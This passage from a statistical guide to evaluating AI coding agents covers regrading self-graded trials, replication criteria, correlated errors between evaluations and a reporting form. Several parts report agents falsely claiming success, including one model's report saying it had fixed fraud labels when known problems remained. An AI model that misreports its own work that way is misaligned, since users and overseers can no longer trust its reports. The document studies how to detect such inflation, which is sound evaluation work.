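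This interval covers only the uncertainty about the unchecked verdicts in these 100 trials. An estimate for a larger pool of similar tasks is less certain, because the score also depends on which tasks were chosen and on chance in the agent's attempts. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the first agent's score as an estimate for that pool is √(4.9² + 3.9²), or 6.3 points.

Checking more claims reduces the error. The table assumes that 75% of the claims hold and that the grader again checks every admitted failure.

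| Claims checked, out of 80 | Standard error for these 100 trials |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6.9 points |
| 40 | 3.9 points |
| 60 | 2.3 points |
| 80 | 0 |

The sample has to be random, because if the agent's developer chooses which claims to submit for checking, the 75% is weak evidence about the rest. When each task has several trials, it is better to sample whole tasks, for the reasons given in the previous section. Each agent needs its own correction, because another agent may make fewer false claims, and the correction is only as accurate as the outside grader.

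### When self-graded trials are worth keeping

Teams most often keep self-graded trials to reduce cost, but how much they save depends on how well the agent's verdicts predict the outside grader's. In the example, the outside grader checked 60 trials and the standard error was 3.9 points. Checking a random 60 of the 100 trials and ignoring the agent's verdicts would have given a standard error of about 4.0 points, so the verdicts added almost no precision. If 38 of the 40 claims had held instead of 30, the standard error would have been 2.0 points, compared with about 3.5 for a random sample of 60. A small pilot can show whether an agent's verdicts are accurate enough to use.

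Private tasks are a stronger reason for a company to grade its own agent. Of the 60 tasks in sudo L7, 38 come from private production code, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private so that models can't learn them. A company may be unable to give its own code to an outside evaluator, yet tasks from that code may resemble its daily work better than any public benchmark. The company's results are most credible if people who don't work on the agent write the tests before any trial runs, and if the company saves every patch. An outsider bound by a confidentiality agreement could then regrade a random sample on the company's machines. Without such a check, the company can still use the results for its own decisions, but they shouldn't count as a replication of a public claim.

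Self-graded trials can also give early warning that an agent has got worse. If an agent normally claims success on 80% of a fixed set of tasks and the figure falls to 60% after an update, the team has good reason to investigate before paying for outside grading. Admitted failures are often more reliable than claimed successes. In the example, 19 of the 20 admitted failures were real. A steady or rising figure is less informative because the new version may be making more false claims of success.

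Heiner and colleagues describe such a difference between two models. They asked agents to make the fraud labels in a training dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but its report began "I've fixed the fraud labeling" when known problems remained. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed and what it could not fix without the actual data. If a team switched from Sonnet to Opus, the rate of claimed successes could rise even if the share of tasks completed stayed the same. The team should therefore regrade a new sample whenever the model changes.

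## Combining several evaluations into one result

Once each evaluation has a score and a margin of error, a team has to judge whether the results agree and whether to average them. Agreement alone isn't enough reason to average them, and an average can have a small margin of error even when the individual results disagree.

### Results that don't belong in one average

An average makes sense only if every result estimates the same quantity. When Ding and colleagues tested offline grading, the grader rejected none of 59 patches. In a later extension, it rejected patches on two of 59 tasks. Combining these as "2 out of 118" would mix patches with tasks. The extension also had a failed control, because the reference patch for one of those two tasks crashed in the same way under normal grading. Ding and colleagues call the extension inconclusive and warn against pooling their tallies. They list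 each result beside the claim it supports and the limits of that claim.

Scores from developers and outsiders often measure different agents. Zhang and colleagues list two SWE-bench Verified scores for Grok 4, an older xAI model: 58.6% in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in xAI's own harness. If both scores cover all 500 tasks, the gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain a difference of at least 13. Because the harnesses differ, the gap isn't a failed replication, and the average of about 66% wouldn't describe either agent.

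The same problem can affect rankings. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness. Using a developer's score for one model and an outside score for another could therefore easily reverse their order. Zhang and colleagues add that averaging over more benchmarks won't fix this, because the effects of different harnesses may not cancel out.

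### Four criteria for agreement

Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, found 50 ways to measure whether a study and its replication agree. None is best for every purpose. Four simple criteria show the main differences:

- **Same direction.** Agent A leads agent B in both evaluations.
- **Overlapping intervals.** The 95% confidence intervals for the two leads have at least one value in common.
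- **Difference judged by its own standard error.** The two leads differ by less than 1.96 × √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard errors.
- **Equivalence.** The whole confidence interval for the difference between the leads falls within a margin that the team fixed in advance.

The table shows how often a second evaluation would meet each criterion after a first one measured a lead of 6 points. Both evaluations have the same number of tasks, but the second draws new ones. If the agents' verdicts differ on a quarter of the tasks, each lead has a standard error of 5 points with 100 tasks and 1 point with 2,500. The equivalence criterion uses a margin of 3 points and a 90% interval.

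| Criterion | 100 tasks, true lead 0 | 100 tasks, true lead 6 | 2,500 tasks, true lead 0 | 2,500 tasks, true lead 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 50% | 88% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Overlapping intervals | Over 99% | Nearly 100% | 2% | Nearly 100% |
| Difference judged by its own standard error | 94% | 99% | Under 1% | 99% |
| Equivalence within 3 points | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

With 100 tasks, none of the criteria reliably distinguishes a lead that holds from one that has disappeared.

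Checking only whether the same agent scores higher again is no better than tossing a coin when the agents are equally good, however many tasks there are. It can also suggest a failed replication when there is little evidence of one, as when GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 swapped ranks on Scale Labs' private tasks. The gap between them shifted by 3.3 points, but that shift has a standard error of about 3.8 points if the two models' results are treated as unrelated.

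Overlapping intervals are too weak a test of whether results agree. With 100 tasks, the intervals for a 6-point lead and a 13-point deficit would still overlap. In larger samples, intervals can also overlap when the difference is real. Gorinova and colleagues reproduce Terminal-Bench scores for Claude Opus 4.6 of 58.0 ± 2.9 in Claude Code and 62.9 ± 2.7 in Terminus 2. These ranges overlap, but if the ± figures are 95% margins, the margin for the difference is 4.0 points, and the gap of 4.9 is larger than chance would usually produce. If they are standard errors, the gap is only 1.2 times the standard error of the difference, which chance could easily produce. A report therefore has to define its ± figures.

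Some replicators check whether the new estimate falls inside the original 95% interval. Even if nothing has changed, an equally large replication will fail this check about 17% of the time, because the new estimate has its own random error.

Judging the difference by its own standard error avoids these faults, but a small study can meet the criterion just because its estimate is imprecise. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) examines the related mistake of counting a replication as successful because neither study found a significant effect. By that rule, 73% of the replications it analysed succeeded. With equivalence tests, fewer than 40% did, even with unrealistically generous margins.

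Equivalence is the only one of the four that requires evidence that the results are close. According to *The replication of equivalence studies* (2022), a 90% interval gives a test at the 5% level. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) uses the stricter 95% interval. With either interval, no result can pass if half the interval's width is greater than the margin. With 100 tasks, the 90% interval in the example extends almost 12 points either side of the difference, so two identical results would fail simply because the evaluations were too small.

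Combining the last two criteria makes this clearer. In the correspondence test, which Heyard and colleagues describe, researchers test for both a difference and equivalence. The results are *different* if only the first test is significant, *equivalent* if only the second is, *trivially different* if both are, and *indeterminate* if neither is. Most small replications of coding evaluations will be indeterminate, and it is better to report that than to choose a criterion that is easier to meet.

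### Pooling is not a test of agreement

Some researchers pool the original evaluation with the replication and count the replication as a success if the average is significant. Suppose the first evaluation finds a lead of 6 points and the second finds none, each with a standard error of 1. The pooled lead is 3 points with a standard error of 0.7, which is highly significant, so the replication would count as a success even though it found no lead.

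Simulations show the same weakness. *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation* (Huang, Pawel and colleagues, 2026) compared nine criteria for replication success in 648 scenarios. Pooling often indicated success when only the animal studies or only the human study had found strong evidence. Most of the criteria also produced more false successes as the true effects varied more between studies. This is a concern for coding evaluations because changing the tasks or harness can change the size of a lead.

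The evidence on pooling is mixed. In *How best to quantify replication success*, Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2021) simulated studies with known true effects. Pooled measures did slightly better than measures based on single studies, except when publication bias was extreme. That exception matters for coding agents because developers choose which scores to publish. Pooling performed poorly in *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure* (Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2024), which used data from two real replication projects. Pooling is more useful for estimating the size of a lead after a team has checked whether the results agree.

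### Errors that several evaluations share

The usual formula for pooling assumes that each evaluation has separate errors. If *K* results are equally precise and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, they carry as much information as

*K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*]

independent results. This is the design effect again, with whole evaluations in place of trials.

| Correlation | Three evaluations count as | Ten count as | Unlimited evaluations count as |
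|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose three evaluations have a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each also has a separate error of the same size. The shared error moves all three results equally, so only the separate errors make them differ. Estimating the standard error of their average from the spread of the results would therefore give about 2/√3, or 1.2 points. The true standard error is √(2² + 2²/3), or 2.3 points. Repeating the evaluation many more times with the same shared error would bring the estimate close to zero, but the true standard error would never fall below 2 points.

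A random-effects meta-analysis doesn't correct for an error that the evaluations share. It widens the margin of error when results disagree more than chance would explain, but a shared error makes them agree.

Correlation has the opposite effect when a team compares two results instead of averaging them. If two leads each have a standard error of 2 points and their errors are uncorrelated, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.8. With a correlation of 0.8, this falls to 1.3 because the shared error cancels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends intervals for differences on the same items for this reason. A team that ignores a positive correlation will therefore underestimate the uncertainty in its average and overestimate the uncertainty in the difference, which makes disagreements harder to detect.

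### Estimating the correlation

The correlation is seldom known, but a team can estimate the part that comes from shared tasks. Two evaluations of the same agents on the same tasks share the differences between tasks but not the chance variation between runs. For a claim about the wider pool of tasks, the correlation is therefore approximately

*r* = 1 − (standard error for these tasks only / standard error for the larger pool)²,

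provided that both evaluations have the same design.

In the earlier example, two agents each ran five times on 100 tasks, and the standard error of the lead was 2.0 points for those tasks and 3.1 for the pool the tasks came from. If two such evaluations used the same 100 tasks, their results would have a correlation of about 0.6. More runs per task would raise the correlation, because they reduce only the error that the evaluations don't share.

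The figure also depends on the kind of task. In its report AI 800-3, NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were fairly consistent on each question about simple tables but varied more from one question to another. The reverse was true for questions about logical fallacies. Two evaluations that shared the table questions would therefore have more strongly correlated errors than two that shared the fallacy questions.

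NIST's preferred method, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates both kinds of variation together. It can give narrower intervals than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions, which a coding team would have to check on its own data.

The spread of the results is a much weaker guide to how correlated the errors are. Leads of 6, 5 and 4 points, each with a standard error of 2, are closer together than they would usually be if the errors were independent, but independent errors would still produce a spread this small about 22% of the time. Three evaluations are too few to determine the correlation, so the team has to report the combined result for a range of possible correlations.

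No choice of correlation allows for faulty hidden tests, which these standard errors leave out, so the team has to consider them separately.

### Official guidance and shared graders

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft of a companion document, AI 800-2, in January 2026. This voluntary guidance covers language models and AI agents, and its three parts deal with choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments on the draft until the end of March.

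*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. The guidance does not cover interpreting results or testing agents, although the network considers many of the practices suitable for agent tests.

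The network wants evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders whenever they compare models, so that differences in grading aren't mistaken for differences between the models. It is more flexible about prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may not show what another can do. Using the same criteria and graders is good advice within one evaluation, but in a joint test it would give every institute the same grading errors. If ten institutes ran the same tasks with the same grader and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, their combined results would carry as much information as 1.2 independent evaluations.

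A joint test can keep both advantages if every institute uses the common grader for comparison and some also regrade their saved patches with a separate one. The network also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. If institutes did this on different samples, they would learn much more about the grader than from ten sets of scores.

### A worked example

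In this hypothetical example, a team wants to know whether agent A fixes more issues than agent B in projects like those in a benchmark. The team has five results, in percentage points. Their standard errors apply to the larger pool of similar tasks.

| Evaluation | What it used | A's lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The benchmark's tasks and tests | +6 | 2 |
| 2 | The same tasks and tests | +5 | 2 |
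| 3 | The same tasks and tests | +4 | 2 |
| 4 | New tasks, a new grader and a new team | +1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | A grader that runs on A's model | +9 | 2 |

The usual method weights each result by 1 divided by its squared standard error. It gives a lead of 5.3 points, with a standard error of 0.9 and a 95% interval from 3.5 to 7.1. The apparent strength of this evidence depends on treating the first three evaluations as independent and accepting the verdicts of A's own model.

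The team first sets evaluation 5 aside because of its grader. It should decide this before seeing the score, since excluding a result for being too high would introduce another bias. If the team has the patches, it can regrade a sample and include the corrected result.

Next, the team averages the first three results, which gives 5 points. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the standard error of this average is 2 × √(2.6/3), or 1.9. The team then combines this average with evaluation 4, giving them weights of 64% and 36%, respectively. The combined lead is 3.6 points, with a standard error of 1.5.

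Because 0.8 is only an estimate, the team repeats the calculation:

| Correlation among evaluations 1 to 3 | Combined lead | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 to 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 to 6.5 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.5 |

A stays ahead at every correlation, but the lower end of the interval falls from 2.2 points to 0.4. The choice of grader affects the estimate more than the correlation does. At a correlation of 0.8, putting evaluation 5 back in without correction would raise the lead from 3.6 points to 5.5.

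The combined figure also assumes that A's true lead is the same on both sets of tasks. A's lead in evaluation 4 is 4 points smaller than its average lead in the first three, and the standard error of that difference is 3.1. The difference isn't significant, but its 90% interval runs from −9.1 to +1.1, so the results aren't equivalent within 3 points either. The comparison is indeterminate, and the report should give both figures beside the average.

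Faulty hidden tests could change the conclusion. Suppose the team thinks the benchmark's tests might favour either agent, and represents this as a further shared error with a standard deviation of 2 points. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard error for the group of three rises from 1.9 to 2.7. The combined lead becomes 2.8 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 6.4, and the team can no longer rule out that B is as good as A. The 2-point figure is a judgement, and regrading a sample of patches from both agents would give it a better basis.

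The evidence is much stronger for a narrower claim that covers only the benchmark's own tasks and rules. Evaluation 4 doesn't bear on that claim, and neither the choice of tasks nor the strictness of the tests counts as a source of error. If the correlation of 0.8 comes entirely from the choice of tasks, only 20% of the variance in each of the first three leads remains. Each lead then has a standard error of 0.9, and their average is 5.0 points with a standard error of 0.5. These three evaluations show clearly that A does better on this benchmark, but they don't establish how much better it is on similar work.

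### A one-page reporting form

Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require the model, the agent harness version, a hash that identifies the environment, and the dataset version. The form below adds what a reader needs to judge whether the results are independent. Each evaluation needs its own copy of the first part.

| For each evaluation | What to write |
|---|---|
| Agents | Model versions, agent harness versions and settings, dates of the runs |
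| Tasks | Dataset version, source, any tasks removed and why |
| Environment | Image hash, memory, processors, time limits, network access |
| Grader | What decides success, who made it, any stake in the result, error rate on patches with known verdicts |
| Trials | Number of tasks, runs of each, retries, crashes and exclusions |
| Result | Score or lead, standard error, and whether it applies to these tasks or a larger pool |

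The second part covers all the evaluations together. The right-hand column continues the example.

| For the combined result | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Claim, and what would count against it | A fixes more issues than B in projects like the benchmark's; a clear lead for B, or equivalence within 3 points of zero, would count against it |
| Shared components | Evaluations 1 to 3: tasks and hidden tests |
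| Results set aside, why, and when the team decided | Evaluation 5, because A's model was the grader; before seeing the score |
| Agreement criterion and margin, fixed in advance | Correspondence test, 3 points |
| Agreement | Evaluations 1 to 3 against 4: indeterminate |
| Range of correlations, and its basis | 0.5 to 1, because evaluations 1 to 3 share tasks |
| Combined result over that range | 3.4 to 3.8 points; the 95% intervals together run from 0.4 to 6.5 |
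| Possible errors outside those intervals | Hidden tests that favour one agent; a further 2 points of shared error would widen the interval to −0.8 to 6.4 |
| Conclusion | A leads on the benchmark; a lead on similar work is likely, but its size is uncertain and faulty tests could account for it |
| Most useful next step | Regrade patches from evaluations 1 to 3, then run more new tasks |
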